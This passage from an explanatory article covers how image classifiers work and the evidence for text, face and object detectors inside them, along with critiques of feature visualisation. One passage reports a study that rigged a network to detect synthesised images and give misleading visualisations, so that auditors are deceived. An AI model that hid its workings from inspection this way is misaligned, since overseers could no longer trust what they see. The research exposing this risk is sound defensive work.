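# Text, face and object-part detectors inside image classifiers, and whether they amount to understanding

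## How an image classifier works and what a detector is

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and names what it shows, choosing from a fixed list. Since 2012 the leading classifiers have been neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic that depend on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers feed the network many labelled photographs, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the network gives the right name most of the time. Nobody writes into the program what a cat or a keyboard looks like.

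Researchers who examined the middle stages of trained classifiers found components that respond strongly to printed text, faces, wheels or lamps, often in networks whose training labels included no such category. Such a component is called a detector because it responds much more to one sort of thing than to others, though how much more is part of the dispute. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) argued that networks learn these detectors because they provide partial information that is useful for the later decision. Readers need a fairly exact account of how a classifier works to judge that claim and the larger claim that such a network has some grasp of what faces or wheels are.

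### From pixels to a name

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper) describes AlexNet, a convolutional network with eight layers and about 60 million weights. Much of the early work on detectors was based on this design.

The photograph enters as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. The first layer has 96 filters. Each filter is a block of 11 × 11 × 3 weights, 363 in all, and works a little like a stencil. The program lays it over one corner of the image, multiplies every weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and records the sum. Then it shifts the filter four pixels and does the same again, until the filter has covered the whole image. Negative sums become zero. In symbols, filter $i$ at position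 $(x,y)$ gives

$$a_i(x,y)=\max\Big(0,\; b_i+\sum_{u,v,c} w_i(u,v,c)\, I(4x+u,\,4y+v,\,c)\Big)$$

where $I$ is the image, $c$ runs over the three colours, $w_i$ are the filter's weights and $b_i$ is its bias. The recorded values form a 55 × 55 activation map, with high numbers where the image resembles the pattern in the filter. Because the weights stay the same at every position, a filter that responds to vertical edges does so wherever in the image the edge lies.

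A unit is one learned filter, and its activation is the value it outputs for an image or for one position in an image. Many authors call a unit a "channel" or "neuron", but *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, uses "neuron" to mean a channel at a single position.

The network applies max pooling after the first, second and fifth layers. Max pooling moves a 3 × 3 window across each map, two positions at a time, and keeps only the highest value in each window. This roughly halves the width of the map and preserves strong responses, but loses their exact positions.

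From the second layer on, filters work on the maps from the layer below instead of pixels. A filter in AlexNet's third layer covers 3 × 3 positions across all 256 maps of the second layer, so it can respond to a combination such as a curve above a dark patch with a certain texture beside it. Units in later layers can therefore respond to patterns made up of simpler patterns. After the fifth layer and its pooling step, the photograph has become 256 maps of 6 × 6, or 9,216 numbers. Two fully connected layers of 4,096 units each follow. Each of these units has a weight for every number in the layer before and outputs one number for the whole image instead of a map.

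The last layer turns those 4,096 numbers into 1,000 class scores, one per name on the list. A function called softmax converts the scores $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. *Feature Visualization* points out that because the probabilities always add up to one, the probability of "cat" can rise simply because the evidence for other classes fell. So if altering a unit raises the probability of "cat", that doesn't necessarily mean the evidence for "cat" increased.

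### How much of the image reaches a unit

The receptive field of a unit is the region of the photograph that can affect its activation at one position. For a first-layer unit in AlexNet it is the 11 × 11 patch under the filter. It grows with depth, because each position in a later map draws on several neighbouring positions in the map below, and each of those already draws on a patch of its own. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the width in closed form:

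$$r=1+\sum_{l}(k_l-1)\prod_{i<l}s_i$$

Here $k_l$ is the width of the filter or pooling window at step $l$, and $s_i$ is the stride at step $i$, the number of positions the filter or window moves at a time. The receptive field grows fast because the strides multiply. By the third convolutional layer of AlexNet, the earlier strides multiply to 4 × 2 × 2 = 16, so a filter only three positions wide adds 2 × 16 = 32 pixels to the receptive field. In the table, "conv" stands for convolution, "pool" for pooling and "fc" for fully connected.

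| Layer | Units | Map size | Receptive field (pixels across) |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 55 × 55 | 11 |
| pool1 | 96 | 27 × 27 | 19 |
| conv2 | 256 | 27 × 27 | 51 |
| pool2 | 256 | 13 × 13 | 67 |
| conv3 | 384 | 13 × 13 | 99 |
| conv4 | 384 | 13 × 13 | 131 |
| conv5 | 256 | 13 × 13 | 163 |
| pool5 | 256 | 6 × 6 | 195 |
| fc6, fc7 | 4,096 each | one number | whole image |

These receptive field sizes are upper limits. Pixels near the centre of the field affect the unit more than pixels at its edge because they have many more paths to it. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) found that this influence falls off roughly along a bell curve and covers only a fraction of the theoretical field. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) measured the fields directly by covering a small patch of an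 image, recording how much a unit's activation changed, and repeating this at about 5,000 positions per image. At pool5, the measured field was about 70 pixels across, compared with a theoretical 195, which is large enough for a face or a lamp but usually not for a whole kitchen. In ResNet-50, a later and much deeper network, the theoretical field is 483 pixels, more than twice the width of a 224-pixel input, so a unit that seems to respond to an object may also be responding to its surroundings.

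### Training

The weights start out as random numbers, so the network's first answers are no better than guesses. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how bad an answer was. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, $L=-\ln p_{\text{correct}}$, where $p_{\text{correct}}$ is the probability the network gave to the true label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

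An algorithm called backpropagation then works backwards from the loss through the layers and computes, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Each weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

with $\eta$ as the step size. This is gradient descent. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained a close relative of AlexNet on batches of 128 images, with 70 passes through 1.3 million photographs. That comes to around 700,000 such steps, and it took twelve days on one graphics card.

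The loss depends only on the final probabilities. It has no term for what a unit in the fourth layer should respond to, and no one inspects the middle layers during training. Each label also gives little guidance. Krizhevsky and colleagues note that one label out of a thousand constrains the network by only about ten bits, as much as the answers to ten yes-or-no questions.

### What the labels cover

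Most of the networks in this literature learned from one of two collections of photographs. The first is the part of ImageNet used for a yearly competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes it. It has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing, and each image has exactly one label out of 1,000 object classes. Some classes are fine-grained, including 120 breeds of dog. To collect the images, the organisers queried search engines in several languages, then paid online workers to vote on whether each picture contained the object, encouraging them to accept cluttered and partly hidden examples. When the organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five wrong labels.

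The labels are accurate, but they leave out nearly everything else in the frame. A photograph labelled "Pomeranian" might also show the owner's face, a sofa and a shop sign, all unlabelled. For a separate contest in locating objects, the organisers drew boxes in about 40 per cent of the training images, but only around the object that the label already named. Russakovsky and colleagues explain that marking the location of every object in more than a million images was not feasible, and marking body parts was even less so. As Yosinski and colleagues point out, none of the thousand classes is "face" or "text", although many of the pictures contain faces. The classes do include at least one object part, "car wheel".

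The second collection, Places, comes from a group based mainly at MIT. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2016), in *Places*, built it around scenes, so each label names the kind of place where the photographer was standing, such as "bedroom", "bookstore" or "canyon". The list of scenes comes from words that can replace "place" in a phrase such as "I am in a place". They combined each scene name with 696 adjectives (messy, sunny, desolate) to get varied search results, and had online workers confirm or reject the candidates. The early version, Places205, has 2,448,873 training images in 205 classes; the later Places365-Standard has 1,803,460 in 365. A bedroom picture has no label for the bed, lamp or window. A word used in both collections can also differ in meaning. "Elevator" is an object in ImageNet, while in Places it covers the door, the interior or the lobby, depending on where the observer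 is.

### Vision transformers

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced a different design, the vision transformer, which many later classifiers use. It cuts the photograph into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, so a 224-pixel image gives 196 of them. It turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds a learned code for the patch's position. It also puts an extra list at the front, called the classification token or summary token, which belongs to no patch. In each layer, several attention heads pass information between the lists. For every patch, a head computes how much weight to give each of the others and mixes in their contents in those proportions. A small two-layer network then processes each list separately, and its hidden elements are the closest equivalent to the units of a convolutional network. The base version has 12 layers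 with 12 heads each. The class scores come from the final state of the summary token. Unlike a convolutional filter, which can draw only on its own neighbourhood, an attention head can draw on the entire image from the first layer, and the network has to learn from data which patches lie next to each other.

### Tools for finding and testing detectors

The simplest way to find out what a unit responds to is to run a large set of photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate the unit most. Zeiler and Fergus show the top nine for each unit. However, some things often appear together in photographs, so a unit whose top nine images all contain dogs may be responding to fur or to lawns.

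Synthesising a unit's preferred image avoids this problem. The researcher starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation, which is gradient ascent on the image with the weights held fixed. This alone tends to produce meaningless high-frequency patterns that excite the unit, so researchers also bias the procedure towards natural-looking pictures, for example by blurring the image slightly at every step. The method helps to separate the features that activate a unit from those that merely occur alongside them, but it usually yields one extreme example, whereas a ranking of photographs can show the whole range from strong to weak responses.

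A linear probe tests a whole layer at once. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) freeze the network, take the activations of one layer, and train a linear classifier to predict the label from those numbers alone. A probe can be trained the same way for any other property that has labels. They compare the probe to a thermometer because it measures the model without influencing it. High accuracy means that the layer contains the information in an easily usable form, but not that later layers use it.

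Ablation means setting a unit's activation to zero on every image and measuring what the network can no longer do. Zeiler and Fergus instead removed whole layers and retrained the smaller network from scratch. This tests something different, because a retrained network may learn to do without a component that the original network depends on heavily.

### Response, use and meaning

If a unit activates strongly on every face in a large test set and on nothing else, it is selective for faces, at least on those images. In practice, selectivity comes in degrees, and researchers measure it in several competing ways. Rankings, synthesised images and probes all provide evidence of this general kind, about which image content accompanies which activations.

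Whether the network's decision uses the unit is a separate question. The later layers might give it weights close to zero, in which case the network would name the same objects without it. Conversely, a unit that responds to a jumble of unrelated things may still matter a good deal to the result. Brain researchers face the same question. *Use and usability* (2026), a paper on how several disciplines talk about representation, points out that information in one brain area plays no part in behaviour unless it reaches other parts of the system, even if an outside decoder could easily read it. *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, a set of experiments on how neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers use the term, treats what a brain area responds to and whether its response is used as separate factors. One study compared a brain area that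 responds only to faces with one that also responds to houses, and another added evidence that a wider network uses the response.

A unit could pass both tests and still leave open whether it means "face". *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) lists three conditions for an internal state to represent a property: the state carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can misrepresent the property. The third condition is the hard one for image classifiers. *Use and usability* gives the example of objects that merely look like faces. Suppose they produce the same activity in a face-selective region of the brain as real faces do. That activity is a mistake if the region has the task of finding faces, but not if the activity only ever stood for a certain arrangement of shapes. The recordings are identical in both cases, so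 on this account something beyond them, such as the task, determines whether the activity is a mistake. A network trained to name a thousand kinds of object, with faces not among them, had no task of finding faces, so it is not obvious what would make its face detector's response a mistake.

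## Text and face detectors in a network trained on ImageNet

Yosinski and colleagues trained a network nearly identical to AlexNet on the same thousand ImageNet classes, and released two free tools for examining it. One shows every unit's activation live while the user puts things in front of a camera. The other synthesises images that strongly activate a chosen unit.

### Watching units respond through a webcam

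The program draws each unit's activation map as a small greyscale picture. Conv5, the last convolutional layer, has 256 maps of 13 × 13 positions, which the program tiles in a 16 × 16 grid. When the user selects a unit, the program enlarges its map and shows the nine training images that activated it most, next to several synthesised images. The user can test a guess about the unit in seconds by moving an object, covering half of it or holding up something else.

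The main example was unit 151 in conv5. The nine training images that activated it most all show human faces, but it also responded to a cat's face in front of the camera and to the faces in a photograph of lions. It kept responding when the faces changed in size, pose, lighting and surroundings. Other units in conv4 and conv5 responded to text, flowers and fruit. This surprised the researchers, since the network could have represented each of these things across many units.

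The final layers were much less steady than the conv5 detectors for faces and text, which stayed fairly stable. A typical webcam picture shows a person and none of the thousand object classes, so Yosinski and colleagues expected low, unchanging probabilities. But camera noise alone changed the probabilities, as well as the activations in the fully connected layers fc6 and fc7.

### Synthesising a unit's preferred image

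The second tool uses gradient ascent on an image $x$, repeating this update many times:

$$x \leftarrow r_\theta\!\left(x+\eta\,\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x}\right)$$

The bracketed part is a step of size $\eta$ that raises the activation $a_i$ of unit $i$. The operator $r_\theta$, called a regulariser, then makes the result slightly more like a natural picture. Yosinski and colleagues combined four regularisers. Pixel values here are differences from the average training image, so a pixel set to zero looks neutral.

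| Regulariser | What it does at each step | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| L2 decay | Shrinks all pixel values by a small fraction | A few extreme pixels that dominate the image |
| Gaussian blur | Smooths the image slightly | Fine, high-frequency patterns |
| Clipping by norm | Sets the faintest pixels to zero | Weak patterning around the main object |
| Clipping by contribution | Sets to zero the pixels that affect the activation least | Pixels that hardly matter to the unit, even bright ones |

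For the last one, they estimated each pixel's contribution by multiplying its value by its gradient and summing over the three colours, because removing each pixel in turn and rerunning the network would be far too slow.

They also tentatively explained why the blur is necessary. In the first layer, the five edge filters tuned to the coarsest patterns had an average activation of 90, against 5.4 for the five tuned to the finest. Later units that use both probably need larger weights on the fine filters, which would magnify fine detail when the gradient travels back to the pixels.

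Yosinski and colleagues chose the strength of each regulariser by trying 300 random combinations of settings and keeping four that gave recognisable images in different styles. The published pictures therefore partly reflect what the researchers found easy to read.

### How training could produce a text unit

Yosinski and colleagues wrote that the network learns to identify unlabelled text and faces "simply because they represent useful partial information" for later classification. They did not derive this, but a small invented example shows how it could happen.

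Suppose a network has three classes, "book jacket", "web site" and "dog", and a hidden unit $h$ that feeds their scores with weights of 2, 2 and −1. For the cross-entropy loss, the gradient on each class score is the probability $p_k$ minus the target $t_k$, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The gradient on $h$ adds these up, each multiplied by its weight:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}=\sum_k w_k\,(p_k-t_k)$$

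Let the current probabilities be 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. On a photograph of a book jacket the sum is

$$2(0.3-1)+2(0.3)-1(0.4)=-1.2$$

A negative gradient means that a higher $h$ would lower the loss, so training pushes $h$ up on this image. By symmetry it does the same on a web site. On a dog the sum is

$$2(0.3)+2(0.3)-1(0.4-1)=+1.8$$

and training pushes $h$ down.

Training can change $h$ only through its incoming weights. As long as $h$ is above zero, each of these weights changes by minus the step size times the gradient on $h$ times the strength of that input. With one image of each class and an input pattern of strength 1, the weight for a pattern that occurs on book jackets and web sites but not on dogs rises by 2.4 step sizes. The weight for a pattern that occurs only on dogs falls by 1.8, and the weight for a pattern common to all three rises by just 0.6. Over many images, $h$ comes to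 respond to whatever book jackets and web sites share and dogs lack, and printed letters are an obvious candidate.

The outgoing weights reinforce this. Once $h$ has activation 1 on the two printed classes and 0 on dogs, training on one image of each class raises both weights of 2 by 0.4 times the step size and lowers the dog weight by 0.8 times the step size. A slight preference from the random starting weights can therefore grow into a clear one.

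The calculation isn't specific to text, though. Straight borders and flat blocks of colour would get the same 2.4, because they too are common on book jackets and web sites and rare on dogs. Training favours any feature that separates these classes, so the unit may end up detecting letters, borders or a mixture of the two. A text unit may even have formed because of watermarks printed across photographs.

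### Whether the explanation holds

Yosinski and colleagues relied on what they saw on the screen, the images that most activated the text units, and synthesised images. They did not set the text units to zero to see which classes the network then recognised less accurately, count the units that responded to text, or measure how often one fired on something else or missed real text.

They did warn that the images a unit responds to most strongly can be misleading. Unit 2 in conv5 responds most strongly to dog faces, but it also responded to flowers on a blanket in the camera image. (Later authors call a unit that responds to unrelated things polysemantic.) None of the unit's top nine images contain flowers, so anyone relying on those images would have called it a dog-face detector. Their second warning was that not all features match natural parts of objects, and that the network may divide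 up the world differently from people.

Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, ran the missing removal test on a related network. They trained an AlexNet on ImageNet without labels, using an objective that makes outputs similar for altered copies of the same picture but keeps different pictures distinguishable. They then showed it images of faces, bodies, scenes, written words and objects, and used a statistical test to find the units selective for each category except objects. To measure recognition, they trained a linear probe to name the ImageNet classes from the network's second-to-last layer. The right name was among the probe's five best guesses for 61.5 per cent of images on average.

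When the researchers set the face-selective units in all layers to zero, the most affected classes included several dog breeds, "seat belt" and "cradle". The ten most affected classes lost 53.2 percentage points on average, but gained 2.4 points when the scene units were silenced instead. Silencing the word-selective units reduced performance on "dust jacket" (another ImageNet name for the book-jacket class), "padlock", "wallet" and several insects. Silencing equal numbers of random units produced no such pattern.

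This is good evidence that such units carry information that recognition depends on. "Seat belt" fits this account particularly well because a person is usually wearing one. The insects fit the warning in the worked example, because units that pass a test for written words evidently also respond to something that insects have. Prince and colleagues suggest this may be thin lines, but also point out that ImageNet contains little lettering, which might be enough to explain the result. Their experiment removed whole groups of units, so it doesn't show how much any single detector, such as unit 151, matters.

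It also shows that the phrase about a later classification decision is too narrow, because this network had no classes to choose between during training and still developed face and word units. A label-trained AlexNet examined for comparison developed them too. Learning to tell pictures apart seems to be enough to produce such units. *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex* reports that face-selective units in networks trained without labels also share most of the tested response patterns of the brain's face area, though they only partly match its sensitivity to the shape of a face.

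Face units can appear even when there are no human faces to learn from, which is a harder problem for the explanation. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used face-detection software and two human raters to remove every ImageNet picture with a human or primate face, as well as cartoons and artworks with faces. That left 662,619 training images in 736 classes. An AlexNet trained on them still had conv5 units that responded more to faces than to any of 204 kinds of object, though these units were less selective than the face units of an ordinary AlexNet.

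That network had no information about human faces during training, so such information cannot have been useful. Xu and colleagues suggest that features learned from other objects can combine to produce a response to faces. The experiment is limited because their screening rule did not cover other animals, so dog and cat faces could stay in the training set, and unit 151 shows that one unit can respond to a person, a lion and a cat. The lower selectivity still suggests that training on human faces sharpens the response.

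Some face selectivity may arise without training. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* describes face-selective units in networks with random weights, and reports that their selectivity fell after training on 500 ImageNet classes without recognisable faces. Prince and colleagues also found selective units in an untrained AlexNet, but fewer of them. In layer fc6, 14.6 per cent of units counted as selective for one of the four categories, against 35.7 per cent after training. The untrained units were also less selective, and their selectivity did not carry over to a second set of test pictures, which was a more demanding test. This suggests that selectivity can first appear by chance but becomes dependable mostly through training.

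### Text units in a document classifier

In a collection of scanned documents, nearly every picture contains text, so the mere presence of text cannot separate the classes. If the explanation is right, a network trained on documents should learn to distinguish kinds and arrangements of text instead. Tensmeyer and Martinez (2017), in *Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Image Classification*, trained networks based on AlexNet from scratch on 320,000 greyscale scans of office documents in 16 categories, such as letter, memo, email and form. They used Yosinski and colleagues' tool to look at the nine image patches that most excited each unit, and sorted the first 100 units of each layer by hand (conv1 has only 96). These are some of their counts:

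| Category | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel lines | 46 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Small text | 3 | 4 | 8 | 23 | 42 |
| Large text | 0 | 16 | 20 | 23 | 12 |
| Handwritten text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Ambiguous | 0 | 0 | 2 | 15 | 8 |

By conv5, more than half of the units that Tensmeyer and Martinez sorted responded to some form of text, and three responded to handwriting, although the training labels did not distinguish handwritten documents from typed ones. Many conv5 units were more selective than the table suggests. One preferred a left-aligned heading followed by wide paragraphs, and another preferred right-aligned text below paragraphs. Both layouts help to identify a document as a letter. When Tensmeyer and Martinez averaged each unit's map over the whole collection, they found that many units beyond the first layer responded only in certain regions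 of the page.

This is what the gradient example suggests, and it at least gives numbers for the detectors. But the evidence is the same kind as in 2015. Tensmeyer and Martinez say that some of their category judgements are subjective, and looking at a unit's nine top patches can miss a second preference, as it did for unit 2. Most of the ambiguous units fired on two distinct kinds of thing. Tensmeyer and Martinez did not remove the handwriting units or measure those units' errors either, so they are inferring how the network uses them from how the documents differ.

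### How far to trust synthesised images

Researchers call this kind of synthesis activation maximisation, or feature visualisation. Erhan, Bengio and others introduced it in 2009, according to *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019). Without a regulariser, the method may produce an image that the network classifies as a bell pepper but that looks like noise to people. Every readable picture therefore depends on both the network and the researcher's idea of what pictures should look like.

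A single synthesized image may also blend several things that a unit responds to. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune dealt with this in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) by sorting a class's training images into ten clusters, averaging 15 images near the centre of each, and starting the synthesis from those averages instead of from noise. This gave separate pictures of red, yellow and green peppers for the "bell pepper" unit, and of the rows of seats and the façade at night for "movie theater". For units in hidden layers, they clustered the 1,000 images with the highest activations out of 50,000, a much larger sample than a top nine.

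Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether synthesised images help people predict what a unit will do. They used Inception-V1, another network trained on ImageNet, and the synthesis method from the Distill article *Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images for a unit, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. With synthesised references they were right 82 per cent of the time (chance was 50 per cent). With ordinary photographs that activated the unit strongly, they were right 92 per cent of the time, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment, photographs had the same advantage for both experts and lay people.

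The synthesised images were clearly informative, but less so than the simpler alternative of showing photographs. Photographs may naturally be better guides to other photographs, but Borowski and colleagues reply that people want an explanation of what a unit does with photographs. A more serious limit, which they acknowledge, is that the two test photographs came from opposite extremes of a unit's range. The test therefore didn't measure whether images reveal a second feature that the unit responds to less strongly. For unit 2, this was the one thing the synthesised images did better, because they partly showed the flowers that the top nine photographs left out.

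Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, went further and asked whether the network processes synthesised images in the same way as photographs. They first made a deliberately deceptive network by adding a small circuit to Inception-V1 that detects whether the input is a photograph or a synthesised image, and switches between two units accordingly. A unit that responds to feathers in photographs then produces a visualisation of a doughnut. They could do this to every unit in the last layer while reducing the network's accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. An inspector who relied on synthesised images to audit someone else's network could be badly misled.

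For an unaltered network, they synthesised images for the class units in the last layer, where each unit's meaning is known. They then compared the activations these images produced in every earlier layer with those produced by photographs, using a scale on which two photographs of the same class score 1 and two of different classes score 0. Through the first two thirds of the layers, a synthesised cat scored about 0 against cat photographs, so its activations were no more like a cat photograph's than an aeroplane photograph's would be. The similarity rose only in the last third. They concluded that these images do not explain how the network processes natural ones.

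They also proved a general limit. Synthesis can at best find the image that activates a unit most, and many different functions can peak at the same image. One unit might respond only to faces, while another responds to the same ideal face and almost as strongly to flowers, and synthesis would produce the same picture for both. Even if one knows exactly which images give the highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are, no method can guarantee a better prediction for a new image than the midpoint between those two activations. This holds for neural networks in general, unless one has strong extra knowledge about the function.

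The theorem rules out a guarantee, but synthesized images can still be useful in practice, and the 82 per cent that Borowski and colleagues measured shows that the units of a real network are easier to interpret than the worst case. The comparison of layers is more troubling, but it covered only class units in one network and one method of synthesis, so it applies to the 2015 text and face units only by analogy. Yosinski and colleagues also found independent evidence for those units when they watched them respond to real faces and text in front of a camera.

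Geirhos and colleagues still consider the method useful, but for exploring a network, not for confirming a hypothesis. Nguyen and colleagues' survey has a good example of both steps. They synthesised images to make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches with no birds. This gave them a hypothesis, which they tested by erasing the bird from a real photograph. The network's caption still included a bird.

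One attempt to repair the method uses a second network, trained to generate realistic pictures, to produce the images. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this makes it unclear whether a detail comes from the network under study or from the generator. However, they found that their generator could depict unnatural things. When they trained a classifier on pictures with swapped colour channels, the synthesised images had swapped colours too.

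*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until the spread of activations in earlier layers matches that of real reference images, instead of maximising the unit's activation. For a hidden unit, the references are the patches that activate it most. The method gives more weight to activations that contribute to the unit, so that grass behind a bird does not appear in the picture of a beak detector. CLIP, a separate image-and-caption model, correctly identified the class for 66.6 per cent of the images VITAL made for ResNet-50, 6.7 per cent of those made with the older Distill method, and 69.1 per cent of real photographs. In a study with 58 people, participants also found VITAL's images easier to interpret. But if a unit's second preference never appears in its top patches, as with the flowers of unit 2, it will be missing from the references too.

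By 2026 the criticism extended to the photographs too. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a collection of real images above some activation threshold tends to consist largely of images that barely cleared it, and that a small change in the threshold can swap many of them. Instead of a cut-off, they propose drawing images from

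$$q(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is how common an image is among natural ones, $s(x)$ is the activation and $\beta$ sets how strongly the activation counts. At $\beta=0$ the formula gives ordinary pictures, and as $\beta$ rises it favours those that activate the feature more. They proved that, for a given average activation, no other distribution stays closer to natural images by a standard measure. To draw such pictures in practice they used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and tested it on features of a large vision model called DINOv3. This brings back the question of what the generator contributes.

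*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied activation maximisation to a model that predicts human brain activity, testing it on brain regions whose preferences were already known. The images synthesised for the fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces, looked like faces across repeated runs. But the image with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like, and the paper recommends choosing representative images by eye. That is reasonable when a region's preference is already established, but when a unit's preference is still in dispute, picking the most face-like image would bias the evidence towards the expected answer.

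## Object detectors in a network trained to name scenes

A dog detector in an ImageNet network is unsurprising, because many of the labels are dog breeds. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by studying a network trained only to name places. Scenes also make units easier to interpret, because a bedroom consists largely of things people have words for, whereas a network might recognise a face from arbitrary patches without names.

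Researchers compared two networks with the AlexNet design. One was trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, and its first guess was correct for 57.4 per cent of ImageNet's test images. The other was trained on the 2.4 million photographs in Places205 and named 50.0 per cent of scenes correctly. A linear classifier trained to name scenes from the ImageNet network's activations reached only 40.8 per cent, so the two networks had learned partly different things.

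The ImageNet network and the scene network differed mainly in their later layers. Zhou and colleagues ran about 200,000 pictures through both networks, half of objects and half of scenes, and picked out the 100 that most activated each layer. At pool2, 55 of the ImageNet network's top 100 were object pictures, compared with 47 for the scene network. At fc7, the counts were 78 and 24.

### Removing parts of an image until the label changes

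To find out what the scene network relied on, Zhou and colleagues divided a correctly classified photograph into segments. They repeatedly removed the segment whose loss least lowered the correct scene's score, until the network misclassified the image. The remaining segments were roughly the minimum the network needed to recognize the scene. They then did the same with photographs from the SUN database, in which people had outlined and named every object, to count how often each kind of object remained.

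| Scene | Objects that remained (per cent of images) |
|---|---|
| Bedroom | Bed 87, wall 28, window 21 |
| Bookstore | Bookcase 96, books 68, shelves 67 |
| Art gallery | Paintings 81, pictures 58 |
| Amusement park | Carousel 75, ride 64, roller coaster 50 |

The network's answer depended on the parts of the picture containing these objects. But a network that recognised only the texture of quilts would depend on the bed too, so the test doesn't show that any unit detects beds. Removing segments one by one can also hide an object's importance. If a lamp and a side table are each enough to identify a bedroom, whichever is removed first will seem unnecessary.

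### Naming what each unit responds to

Zhou and colleagues next studied individual units by moving an 11-pixel patch across the images that activated each unit most and mapping the areas that affected its response. They centered these maps on the point of strongest response and averaged them to find the unit's actual receptive field. In the scene network, the average width of these fields grew from about 18 pixels at pool1 to 37 at pool2, 60 at conv4 and 72 at pool5, and the widths in the ImageNet network were almost the same. Knowing a unit's receptive field let the researchers cut out the part of each photograph that had activated it.

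For each unit, crowd workers saw the 60 cut-outs that activated it most strongly. They described the common theme in their own words, marked the cut-outs that did not fit, and assigned the theme to one of six groups, ranging from simple colours and lines to whole scenes. Three deliberately wrong images served to catch careless work. A unit's precision was the share of its cut-outs that fitted the theme, a measure that *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) later disputed. To compare the six groups, Zhou and colleagues kept only units with a precision above 75 per cent, which were about 60 per cent of the units in each layer.

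In both networks, early units mostly responded to colours and simple elements, and later ones more often to objects. The ImageNet network had more units for object parts, while the scene network had more for whole objects, even though it was trained without object labels. At pool5, 141 of the scene network's 256 units detected objects. Fifteen of these detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps, with each lamp unit preferring a different type of lamp. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the other 115 units may reflect unfinished learning, or may represent scenes through textures or parts, complementing the object detectors.

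The paper gives no matching count of non-object units for the ImageNet network. That network's pool5 layer had 15 units for dogs and several more for dogs' legs and bodies, and the objects its units detected mostly followed the ImageNet labels. The building and lamp detectors in the scene network are therefore better evidence that a network can form detectors for objects that have no labels in its training data.

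### Common objects and useful objects

A network may develop detectors for some objects and not others because those objects appear most often in its training pictures, or because they help it tell the classes apart. Yosinski and colleagues' claim about useful partial information requires the second explanation to be true.

The two explanations predict different numbers of wall and bed detectors. Suppose there are ten equally common types of room, 90 per cent of the pictures of each type show a wall, and 90 per cent of bedroom pictures, but no others, show a bed. Walls are then ten times as common as beds, but finding a wall leaves the probability of "bedroom" at 10 per cent, while finding a bed raises it to 100 per cent. The network should have more wall detectors if frequency matters most, and more bed detectors if usefulness matters most.

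Zhou and colleagues tested this with 8,220 fully annotated SUN photographs from the same 205 scene types. They measured each object's frequency by counting how often it appeared, and its usefulness by counting the scene types that it identified better than any other single object did. The number of pool5 units that detected an object had a correlation of 0.54 with its frequency and 0.84 with its usefulness. Squaring these correlations shows that frequency alone can account for about 29 per cent of the variation in unit numbers, and usefulness alone for about 71 per cent.

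If frequency alone determined which detectors formed, it should have been the better predictor. The result is also consistent with the gradient example in the previous section, where the weight for a pattern common to all classes grew only a quarter as much as the weight for a pattern that separated the classes.

However, common objects may also tend to be useful ones. To find out whether frequency matters in its own right, one needs the partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains between frequency and the number of units once usefulness has been taken into account:

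$$r_{nf\cdot u}=\frac{r_{nf}-r_{nu}\,r_{fu}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{nu}^2)(1-r_{fu}^2)}}$$

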